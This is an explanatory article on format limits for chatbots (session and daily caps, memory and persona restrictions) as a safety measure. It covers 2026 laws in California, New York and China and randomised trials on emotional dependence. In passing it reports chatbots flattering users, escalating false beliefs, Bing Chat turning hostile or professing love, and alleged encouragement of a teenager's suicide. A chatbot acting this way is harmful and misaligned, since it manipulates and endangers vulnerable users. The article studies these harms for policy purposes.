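# Restricting the format of chatbot conversations as a safety control

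## Format limits, content filters and the laws that now require them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in writing or speech. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The company that runs a chatbot, its operator, can make it safer with content filters, which check each message and block or rewrite the ones that look dangerous. The operator can also set format limits, which control how the conversation runs rather than individual messages. For instance, they can restrict how many minutes a conversation may last, what character the chatbot presents, or whether it can draw on what the user typed last week.

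Format limits matter because some harms build up over many messages. A user may come to feel a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Researchers call this emotional dependence and usually measure it by questionnaire. A conversation may also escalate, becoming more harmful as it continues, as when a chatbot repeatedly endorses a false belief, even though each reply might pass a filter. Lawmakers worry most about teenagers. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of 13-to-17-year-olds had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. In 2026, California, New York and China adopted rules that cover the format of such conversations as well as their content.

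### The parts of a conversation

A language model keeps nothing between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software combines the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text, which the model processes before it generates a reply. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can process at once. Anything in the window, including the chatbot's own earlier mistakes, can shape the next reply. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software usually cuts or summarises the oldest part. A context reset clears the whole conversation, so earlier messages no longer influence the model's replies.

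The operator's instructions at the top of that text are called the system prompt. Users normally do not see it, though some products let them add their own instructions. A system prompt is the easiest way to give a chatbot a persona, meaning the character it presents: its name, manner, claimed feelings and relationship to the user. Training also shapes the persona, which is one reason a chatbot can depart from the character its system prompt describes.

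Persistent memory is information from earlier conversations that a chatbot uses in later ones. The software stores selected facts or a summary and inserts them into the context of a new conversation. Turning memory off stops this reuse, but the operator can still keep every transcript on its servers. The laws below do not always regulate both reuse and storage.

"Session" is the most confusing of these terms because it can mean either one sitting, from opening the app to leaving it, or one thread, a single conversation with its own history. A user may go through five threads in a sitting or return to the same thread for months. A session cap limits the length of one continuous conversation in minutes or turns. If the cap counts sittings, it interrupts the user, who can later return to a troubled thread with all its earlier messages still in context. If it counts threads, it clears the context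 but lets the user open another thread at once. A daily cap, which limits a user's total time or messages in a day, stops users from getting around the limit by opening new threads. It does not prevent displacement, where the restricted use moves to another account, another product or another time of day.

Open-ended chat is free typing or speech on any subject, with no set task or end. A structured mode follows set steps or choices, such as a branching story or a scripted exercise. Some operators have moved minors from open-ended chat to structured modes. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, did so in late 2025.

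A companion chatbot is one that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, whether or not anyone sells it for that purpose. California's statutory definition also depends on what the system can do, so an operator cannot avoid these laws by calling its product an assistant. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it includes systems that recall past interactions and can meet a user's social needs when prompted.

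### Telling a format limit from a content filter

Most rules can be classified by whether applying them requires reading the messages. A rule is a format limit if a person with a clock, a message counter and access to the product's settings, but not to transcripts, could enforce it and later confirm that the operator had enforced it. If applying the rule requires reading the transcript, it is a content filter. A content filter may rely on a person, a list of forbidden phrases, a classifier (a model that scores each message for signs of, say, self-harm) or the chatbot's own model, trained to refuse certain requests.

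A one-hour cap passes easily. The clerk must decide how to treat a user who leaves the app open and walks away, but needs only timestamps to do that.

A ban on flattery fails because whoever applies it has to read both the praise and the thing praised. "This is a brilliant essay" is flattery if the essay is poor and a fair judgement if it is brilliant. An operator can write "do not flatter" in the system prompt, and this may help, but the model still has to judge whether the praise is deserved.

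A ban on claiming to be human restricts both the format of a chatbot's persona and the content of its replies. A clerk can check much of it from the settings, by confirming that the chatbot has no human surname or invented childhood, that the screen carries an "AI" label, and that the system prompt forbids the claim. These settings don't depend on what a particular user types. But even a chatbot with a perfect system prompt may answer yes when a lonely user asks "are you real?", and only the transcript would reveal it.

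A chatbot that ends abusive conversations uses a content filter to trigger a format limit. The system first judges the messages to be abusive, then closes the thread, whatever the user types next. Any limit triggered by detecting distress, obsession or a dangerous topic has the same structure, and it can work no better than its detector.

An auditor can use logs and settings to prove that an operator applied a pure format limit. Auditing a mixed rule also requires a sample of transcripts. Users cannot get around a timer by rewording their messages, because it does not process the text, but for the same reason it will cut off a chemistry revision session as readily as a harmful one.

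Microsoft improvised the best-known early example. In February 2023 it opened a chatbot inside its Bing search engine to early users, and in some long conversations the chatbot turned hostile or declared its love for the user. Microsoft then capped Bing Chat at five turns per session and fifty per day, counting one user message and one reply as a turn. It said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. After the fifth turn, the software cleared the context and the user had to start a new topic. Microsoft began raising the caps within days. The episode is good evidence that an operator can impose a cap quickly, but it is hard to tell which limit was effective because the session cap, daily cap and context reset were introduced together.

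### California: from a reminder to a cap

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relied on a break reminder that users could ignore. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative analysis of the later bill, lists the duties SB 243 placed on operators who knew that a user was a minor. Operators had to disclose that the user was talking to an AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and by default show a notice telling the user to take a break and repeating that the chatbot was not human. The notice had to appear at least every three hours of continuing interaction, so a child who talked for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would never have seen it.

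The legislature also passed a tougher bill in 2025, AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and promised to build on SB 243 instead. The result was SB 1119, which he signed on 10 September 2026. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors.

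SB 1119 requires operators who admit children (anyone under 18) to set four defaults from 1 July 2027. The numbers stayed the same over the summer of 2026, but the wording around them changed, so summaries written before September can be misleading. The table compares the Assembly committee's description of the 25 June version with the signed text, which the legislative tracking site GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026).

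| Default for a child | Version of 25 June 2026 | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Ephemeral mode": the operator deletes conversation data within 48 hours, unless a parent consents to memory | Persistent memory off, with a conditional exception at 16 and 17 |
| Push notifications | Off during specified hours | Off |
| Session cap | One hour on a single conversation | One hour in a single continuous usage session |
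| Daily cap | Two hours | Two hours across all companion chatbots under the operator's control |

The signed text sets no default for custom system prompts, so an operator does not have to stop children from writing their own instructions for the chatbot's character. It must still deal with any forbidden behaviour that results.

The signed act applies the session cap to "a single continuous usage session" instead of "a single conversation", which suggests a sitting rather than a thread. The child must therefore stop after an hour, but the cap does not in itself require a fresh context when the child returns. The act does not define a session or specify how long a pause must last before a new one begins. If a five-minute break restarts the clock, the one-hour cap is close to a compulsory break reminder, and only the two-hour daily cap limits total use. The daily cap applies to each operator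 separately, so a child who uses up two hours with one company can go on to another.

The rule on memory is the most intricate of the four. The act defines persistent conversational memory as the incorporation of prior conversations for use in future ones, excluding information that the operator needs to keep the child safe, identify the user, apply preferences or maintain device settings. The rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. Saved conversations that they choose to reopen do not count as memory, provided the operator does not use them to build a lasting profile. An operator may also provide memory by default to this age group if it has effective controls to prevent memory from weakening its other safety measures, such as stopping the chatbot from recalling or extending talk on risky topics, or limiting conversations of many turns. Because the allowance for saved conversations begins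 at 16, reopening an old thread seems to count as memory for anyone younger. Under the memory default, a 14-year-old would then start each time with an empty context, a reset that the session cap does not provide.

Only a parent may change these settings, through an account linked to the child's, and the operator must let the parent adjust each one. A parent can, for example, raise the daily limit to five hours or turn memory on. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults are fixed, so the children whose parents are least involved get the strictest settings. The caps will also apply to some adults, because an operator must either determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. If it chooses the second option, it may not loosen the defaults until it actually knows that a user is an adult.

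In addition to the four defaults, the act lists fourteen behaviours that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent with children. Several of these rules limit the persona and are mixed in the sense above: those against claiming to be sentient, human or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, and claiming to understand the child through a special relationship. Others are content rules, such as the one against praise out of proportion to its context. One rule protects the format limits by barring the chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. Operators must also provide usage reminders and repeat the notice that the chatbot is an AI during long interactions, but the act sets no interval for either.

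SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. Eichen and Leong say the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and most new duties start on 1 July. These dates suggest that the reminder requirement lapses six months before the caps replace it. This is an inference from the text, and an operator would be unwise to rely on it to switch off reminders in January.

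Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm because an operator ignored the defaults can sue. Independent audits begin by 1 January 2029, with operators below $500 million in annual revenue exempt until 2032. The auditor's report must describe the measures an operator adopted against risks to children and document the tests of whether they work, which gives operators a legal reason to test whether their limits work. The act does not explain why it chose one hour and two hours, and the legislature's formal findings concern only the confidentiality of audits.

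### New York: twelve features and no timer

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve categories of "unsafe AI companion features" that an operator may not provide to minors, but it sets no time cap. The table sorts the categories by whether the clerk could apply the rule without a transcript.

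| Kind of rule | Features that the law bars for minors |
|---|---|
| Format | None |
| Mixed, mainly persona | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions; stating or implying a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user; offering personal opinions or emotional appeals; deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature |
| Mixed, memory | Using health or personal information from more than twelve hours earlier or from any previous session |
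| Mixed, product design | Optimising engagement in ways that override the safety guardrails |
| Content | Flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions; promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit material |
| Open | Other features that the attorney general identifies by regulation as simulating companionship or deceiving minors |

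Some of these placements are debatable. An operator can decide in advance, as a choice about persona, that its chatbot will never speak of "my opinion", but a breach appears only in what the chatbot writes. Engagement is also hard to place, because it results from how the company trained and tuned the product, while the statute refers to outputs. The last category could still lead to a pure format limit, because the attorney general's power extends to any design feature that simulates companionship. As enacted, though, the law would allow a 13-year-old to talk to a compliant chatbot for eight hours without a pause. The only required interruption comes from an earlier New York statute, in force since 5 November 2025, which also requires companion operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York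 State* reports that operators must interrupt extended use with regular notices.

The memory rule comes closest to a format limit. It bars the chatbot from using information about the user's mental or physical health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" if it acquired that information more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The chatbot therefore can't use something a child confided ten minutes ago if a new session has begun since, and the twelve-hour limit applies within a single long session. These limits can be applied without reading the conversation, but deciding whether a fact is "personal" requires reading it. An operator can avoid that judgement by carrying nothing over between sessions and dropping everything older than twelve hours, which is a cruder rule than the law requires.

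Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, a commentary for businesses, that the statute restricts using information but not storing it, and that it leaves "session" undefined. Brinsa also passes on an objection from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, the statute may bar the chatbot from using what it learned to warn the child. The objection is strong because the harm is physical and the fix is simple. California's definition of memory already excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so the same warning would be lawful there.

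The two states also differ in how strictly they treat failures. California requires reasonable measures, and an operator can show that it took them. New York's definition covers a feature that produces the listed behaviour "at any point" in an interaction, and Brinsa reports that the Forum considers it uncertain whether one stray output could make an operator liable. This is a serious legal risk under a mixed rule, because an operator can set the persona correctly for every user and still be unable to guarantee every sentence the model writes. The attorney general may seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

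The law covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including many products not sold as companions. It exempts a chatbot that operators offer solely for customer service, or solely for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if the chatbot is unable to respond on other topics. Tools for a company's internal use are exempt without that condition. A bank's help bot that will discuss a teenager's breakup, for example, is not exempt. To qualify, the operator needs either a topic filter, which reads messages, or a structured mode with a fixed set of choices. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework and coding tools. The exemption partly addresses that complaint, since a coding assistant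 that can do nothing else would seem to qualify as technical assistance, but it would not cover a general assistant that a pupil uses for homework.

As in California, users of unknown age receive the protections for minors, because an operator may provide the listed features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor.

The bill text sets the start date at 1 January 2027. Yanes gives the same date, as does Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). However, Bot Mutiny's blog post on the bill, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), mentions a news report giving 1 June 2027 and warns that the governor's approval memo may have changed the date. An operator should prepare for January and check the memo.

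### Other American states

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026, shortly before the new California and New York statutes. Laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to detect and respond to expressions of suicidal thinking. Some require the disclosure only at the start, and others require operators to repeat it during long conversations. Ten of the twelve add duties for minors, which generally include blocking sexual content, avoiding devices such as points or rewards that maximise engagement, and giving parents tools to manage screen time. Washington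 forbids chatbots to present themselves as human to a user of any age. Connecticut's law resembles the bill that Newsom vetoed. It bars operators from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of specified harmful interactions. The format rules in these laws are mostly notices and parental tools. The common duties that Tobey and colleagues describe do not include fixed default caps like California's.

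### China

China's rules cover adults as well as children. Five government departments, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services on 10 April 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) confirms that the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are excluded unless they involve such interaction. The measures are narrower in scope than New York's rules because they apply based on the emotional relationship, not the ability to converse.

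The main time rule requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, by pop-up or within the conversation. Legal summaries disagree about who must receive it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an English guide by an international law firm, lists it among the steps a provider must take once a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Tokyo law firm's complete Japanese translation, has two separate sentences in Article 18. One requires a conspicuous notice that the content comes from an AI when the provider finds signs of dependence. The other requires the two-hour reminder without that condition. The full translation is the better guide here, and it makes the reminder a pure format limit that applies to every user. If the Latham & Watkins summary were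 right, the rule would be mixed, because a provider would have to detect dependence, by usage hours or by reading messages, before the reminder applied.

The Measures restrict personas for minors more than either American law does. Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships, and they need a guardian's consent to provide any other service of this kind to a child under 14. They must also build a minor mode with options for usage-time limits and periodic reminders of reality, and parents must be able to block particular characters and restrict spending. The Measures don't set a number of hours, so the provider or the parent chooses the limit.

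When a user asks to exit by button, voice command or keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Providers must also give notice before shutting down a service, where they can. Article 8 prohibits pandering to users so heavily that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. This content rule is hard to apply because it depends on effects on the user's life that can't be seen in any single reply.

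Fines are small by American standards. They range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or refusal to correct a violation, and can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The safety assessment may be the heavier obligation. A provider must file one with the provincial authorities before launching a service, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service.

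## Which kinds of chatbot use go with emotional dependence

A limit on chat time, voice, persona or memory can prevent emotional dependence only if the thing it restricts helps to cause that dependence. Heavy users may be more dependent because they use chatbots for longer, or they may use chatbots for longer because they already lack company. A randomised trial can separate these explanations for anything the researchers assign by chance, because random assignment spreads lonely and sociable people evenly across the groups. For anything participants choose themselves, even a trial can show only a correlation with dependence.

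### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of using ChatGPT over four weeks. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, recruited American adults online and asked them to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished and followed the rules. Their average age was about 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

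The researchers randomly assigned each participant a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a conversation task (open-ended, personal or non-personal). Text users got ChatGPT's default behaviour, while system prompts told the neutral voice to be professional and the engaging voice to be more responsive and expressive. A difference between voice and text could therefore come from the persona as well as the medium. People in the open-ended group talked about whatever they liked. The others received a new subject each day, such as what they were most grateful for (personal) or how historical events shaped modern technology (non-personal).

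Participants filled in four questionnaires:

- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4, on the eight-item UCLA scale, which asks about feelings of isolation.
- **Socialisation**, from 0 to 5, on the Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks about contact with family and friends.
- **Emotional dependence**, from 1 to 5, on the "craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale, which the researchers reworded to refer to a chatbot instead of a person.
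- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which covers compulsive use that damages other parts of life.

Dependence was low from the start, averaging 1.45 after the first week. Most participants also did little more than the study required, averaging 5.32 minutes a day. Daily use was highest for open-ended chat, at 6.02 minutes, compared with 5.12 for personal and 4.92 for non-personal conversation. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Participants were randomly assigned to formats, so the extra minute of open-ended chat is an effect of the format. The gap between text and voice is less certain because the researchers had to estimate text times from the messages.

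The table gives the main results in points on each scale. Each figure is a difference in final scores between people with the same starting score, age and gender. For the format figures, daily usage time is also the same.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialisation | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.040 | +0.012 | −0.074 | −0.029 |
| Engaging voice, against text | −0.034 | +0.030 | −0.114 | −0.041 |
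| Non-personal, against open-ended | +0.022 | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.014 |
| Personal, against open-ended | +0.032 | −0.012 | −0.058 | −0.030 |
| One standard deviation more daily time | +0.034 | −0.054 | +0.106 | +0.040 |

People in the personal group ended slightly lonelier than those in the open-ended group but less dependent on the chatbot. Using either voice was associated with less dependence than using text. People who talked for longer each day scored worse on all four scales. These differences are small: each standard deviation of extra daily time was associated with a 0.106-point increase in dependence, about a seventh of the standard deviation of the starting scores.

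The format results are also weaker than the published significance tests suggest. The regression table lists 981 observations, but its degrees of freedom fit 4,905 rows, or five for each participant. Counting each person five times makes the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, too small. For the effect of a voice on dependence, the published standard error is 0.020, but it would be about 0.044 if each person were counted once. An estimate is normally significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. With the larger standard errors, the effect of the engaging voice is still significant, at 2.6 standard errors from zero, and the effect of daily time is clearly significant. The effects of the neutral voice and personal conversation are not, and neither are any of the format effects on loneliness.

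Fang and colleagues' other model, which used the scores from every week and accounted for repeated answers from the same person, supports this correction. No mode or task had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, while longer daily use was still associated with worse scores on all of them. This evidence gives operators little reason to replace text with voice or to steer users towards personal subjects.

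The advantages of voice also faded with heavy use. At the average daily usage time, neutral-voice users scored 0.027 points lower than text users on problematic use, but the difference disappeared at one standard deviation above the average. Heavy users of the neutral voice also socialised less than comparable text users. For dependence itself, the fading was too small to distinguish from chance. Dependence rose more steeply with usage time among people given non-personal subjects than among those in open-ended chat, which counts against assuming that impersonal conversations are safe. These patterns have the same problem with standard errors, and they also rely on usage time, which participants chose for themselves.

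### Why the result for time is a correlation

After their five minutes, participants chose when to stop. Comparing people with the same starting scores removes some of the resulting bias, but it can't account for needs that arise later. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot for longer and also finish the month lonelier, and the extra minutes will then appear to explain the loneliness. The researchers also took the starting score for dependence after a week of use, so it already includes any attachment formed in the first days.

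Some of the dependence may have causes that predate use of the chatbot. In the trial, people who had used companion chatbots before finished with higher dependence. Similarly, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a longitudinal study, found that participants' experiences with their own AI companions strongly predicted how they saw a generic study chatbot not designed for companionship. This could reflect a lasting trait or a habit learned from the earlier companion. In either case, an operator may have dependent users even if its product's format did little to cause their dependence.

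Usage data can mislead when people choose between voice and text themselves. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion study to the trial, used automated classifiers to detect emotional signs in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when Fang and colleagues assigned the mode at random in the trial, text conversations had the most emotional content. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, although the two samples also differed in other ways.

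The trial by Fang and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample during the month, and so did socialising, but holidays or the season could explain both. The trial can therefore rank chatbot formats against one another, but it can't show whether using any of them is better or worse than not using a chatbot.

These data also provide little evidence about the caps legislators have chosen. Average use ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes a day, so even the heaviest user averaged less than half of California's one-hour session cap. The researchers watched for extreme use and saw none. Predicting the effect of a two-hour limit from these data would require assuming that the same relationship holds at four or more times the heaviest use in the sample.

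### Heavy users in ordinary life

Phang and colleagues compared "power users" of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with randomly chosen users of the same mode, analysing more than three million conversations in all. Power users were those who, on at least one day, ranked among the mode's top 1,000 users by number of messages. Emotional signs were generally more common among power users, and a small group of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. Platform-wide averages can therefore look reassuring while a minority of users are in difficulty. A daily cap would mostly affect the heaviest users, but not all of them are emotionally involved.

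The same study surveyed 4,076 users, and the two groups differed much less in their answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to report distress when its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of each group saw it as a friend. The survey may have missed the most attached users, because answering was voluntary and it appeared on the website, while advanced voice had first launched on phones. The classifiers can instead overstate dependence, because they detect emotional language, which someone can use in a single bad week without being dependent.

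Longer follow-up suggests that heavy use tends to last. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start were more likely to do so later, and they had come to use it more for companionship and to confide in it more. Sustained use went with lower well-being. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link. Early use did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and current use.

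That pattern could arise because chatbots replace human company, or because people who have lost touch with friends turn to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is unknown. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for that survey.

### Trials that varied manner, topic and memory

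Later trials randomised some of the features that Fang and colleagues had left fixed or mixed together. In the most informative, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomised whether the chatbot was warm and relationship-seeking or cool and formal, whether conversations were about personal matters or government policy, and whether the model could access earlier chats. They set the chatbot's manner by adjusting the model's internal activations, which gave them finer control than a written instruction and was harder for participants to override.

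The chatbot's manner had a clear effect on participants. Those with a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 6 points higher on separation distress, measured as sadness when conversations ended, and 10 points higher on feeling understood, both on 100-point scales. They also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking and fell when this behaviour became extreme.

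The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that resembles dependence. They estimated that one additional person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cool one, and for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. Over the month, relationship-seeking chatbots had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health. The trial therefore supports persona limits as a way to reduce attachment, but it does not show that reducing attachment improves well-being.

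Kirk and colleagues and Fang and colleagues found conflicting effects of conversation topic. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned emotional conversations scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those assigned politics, and the gap widened over the month. In the MIT and OpenAI trial by Fang and colleagues, personal conversations were associated with less dependence than either open-ended or non-personal ones. The results may conflict partly because the measures differ. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on its advice, which come more naturally after talking about one's own life than about policy, whereas the craving scale measures need and distress. Since Fang and colleagues' topic effect is also statistically fragile, Kirk and colleagues' later trial deserves more weight, though chiefly as evidence about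 reliance.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, letting the chatbot use earlier chats mostly had no effect. Participants did notice the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 when it could use earlier chats and 33 when it could not. They also saw the chatbot with memory as slightly more of a friend and more conscious.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in *Tailored to you*. In their study, 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous sessions, another's a profile drawn from a survey, and a third's started afresh each time. Changes in how close participants felt to the chatbot came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalisation. Personalisation did change how people sought advice and shared information.

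"Exposure" here means time over the five days. Every group had the same number of sessions, so the researchers did not test whether fewer would have produced less closeness. In a pilot, the model sometimes intensified the emotion in a conversation, so they instructed it not to do so in any group. Memory might have a larger effect when combined with a persona that plays on feelings, and a companion chatbot can remember months of conversation rather than five days.

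People can grow closer to a chatbot even when it has no memory of past conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was sycophantic (it actively affirmed their views), neutral or challenging, and a fourth group had no chatbot. The software cleared the history after every conversation, yet people using the sycophantic and neutral chatbots felt increasingly understood. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the same kind of feeling declined over four weeks, whatever the chatbot's manner. The two trials used different questions and topics, and neither result explains why the other differed.

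People with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. Only a context reset separated the sessions in this trial, and it did not prevent the drop in satisfaction or the inclination to confide in the chatbot.

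### Trials that compared use with no use

None of those trials randomised the amount of chatbot use in a way that would test a cap on it. Two other trials come closer because they compared people who used a chatbot with people who did something else or stopped using one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), by Guingrich and Graziano, assigned people to spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The trial involved 183 people and lasted 21 days, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. The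 trial suggests that ten minutes a day with a companion chatbot does not quickly make most people dependent, though with so few participants it could easily have missed a small harm.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked common AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

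This is the best causal evidence that ordinary chatbot use can make people lonelier, and it came from people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A limit aimed only at companionship would not address people turning to AI instead of each other for this kind of help.

The trial is weaker evidence for a daily cap. Usual daily time made no difference to how much loneliness fell when people stopped, though people who had held an account for longer did gain more. If minutes were what mattered, the heaviest daily users should have gained most. Daily time was self-reported, which could hide a real relationship. Even so, the trial tested only stopping completely, which is a different treatment from cutting use from three hours a day to two.

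The trial also leaves the question of dependence largely open. Zhao and colleagues did not measure emotional dependence. Problematic use was lower in the 14-day group two weeks after the ban, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants had to agree to go without AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people most attached to it. They also knew which group they were in, and 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, though the researchers adjusted for the missing answers.

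Guingrich and Graziano's trial tested giving people a chatbot for three weeks, while Zhao and colleagues' trial tested removing one that was already part of daily life, so the results don't necessarily conflict, though they seem to. The greater effect among long-standing users fits the possibility that harm takes months to build up. If so, a trial that introduces a chatbot for three or four weeks would miss it.

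### What teenagers describe

The trials above that report participants' ages studied adults, but the strictest format limits apply to children. The main evidence here on teenagers comes from their own accounts. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. A language model inferred from each post whether its writer was probably between 13 and 17. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95% of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts by teenagers.

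The posts describe comfort, practice for difficult conversations and a place to explore identity, but also lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and guilt about leaving a character who seemed upset. They can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, so posts about untroubled use were unlikely to be included.

From these accounts Namvarpour and colleagues propose three components that make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship. Each corresponds roughly to a format limit, although the match is an inference and nobody has measured the components' separate effects:

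- **A responsive present.** The chatbot answers at once, at any hour, in words fitted to what the user has just said. A time cap restricts this availability but leaves the replies as attentive as before.
- **A shared past.** Users come to expect that the chatbot will remember them and stay recognisably the same. Limits on persistent memory act on this directly, though some users copied old conversations into new accounts to keep the history going.
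- **A social other.** A stable name, personality and apparent feelings make it seem that somebody is there. This is what persona limits restrict.

The trials most strongly support limiting how the chatbot behaves towards users, since Kirk and colleagues varied its manner at random and attachment changed with it. The support for limiting memory is weaker, because closeness grew without memory and adding it made little difference over a few weeks. Experiments on time spent with chatbots have tested only a few minutes of use a day or complete abstention. For the hours in between, where the legal caps apply, the evidence is only correlational.

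The teenagers' accounts also suggest that a limit could itself cause distress. One user described having a panic attack when they found the site unavailable, and another said that an age restriction had taken away something that helped their mental health. Some accepted the case for protecting minors but objected to losing access abruptly. An operator that imposes a cap on users who are already attached should expect some of them to react as they would to an outage, and should plan to introduce the cap gradually and provide another source of support.

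## How long conversations become harmful

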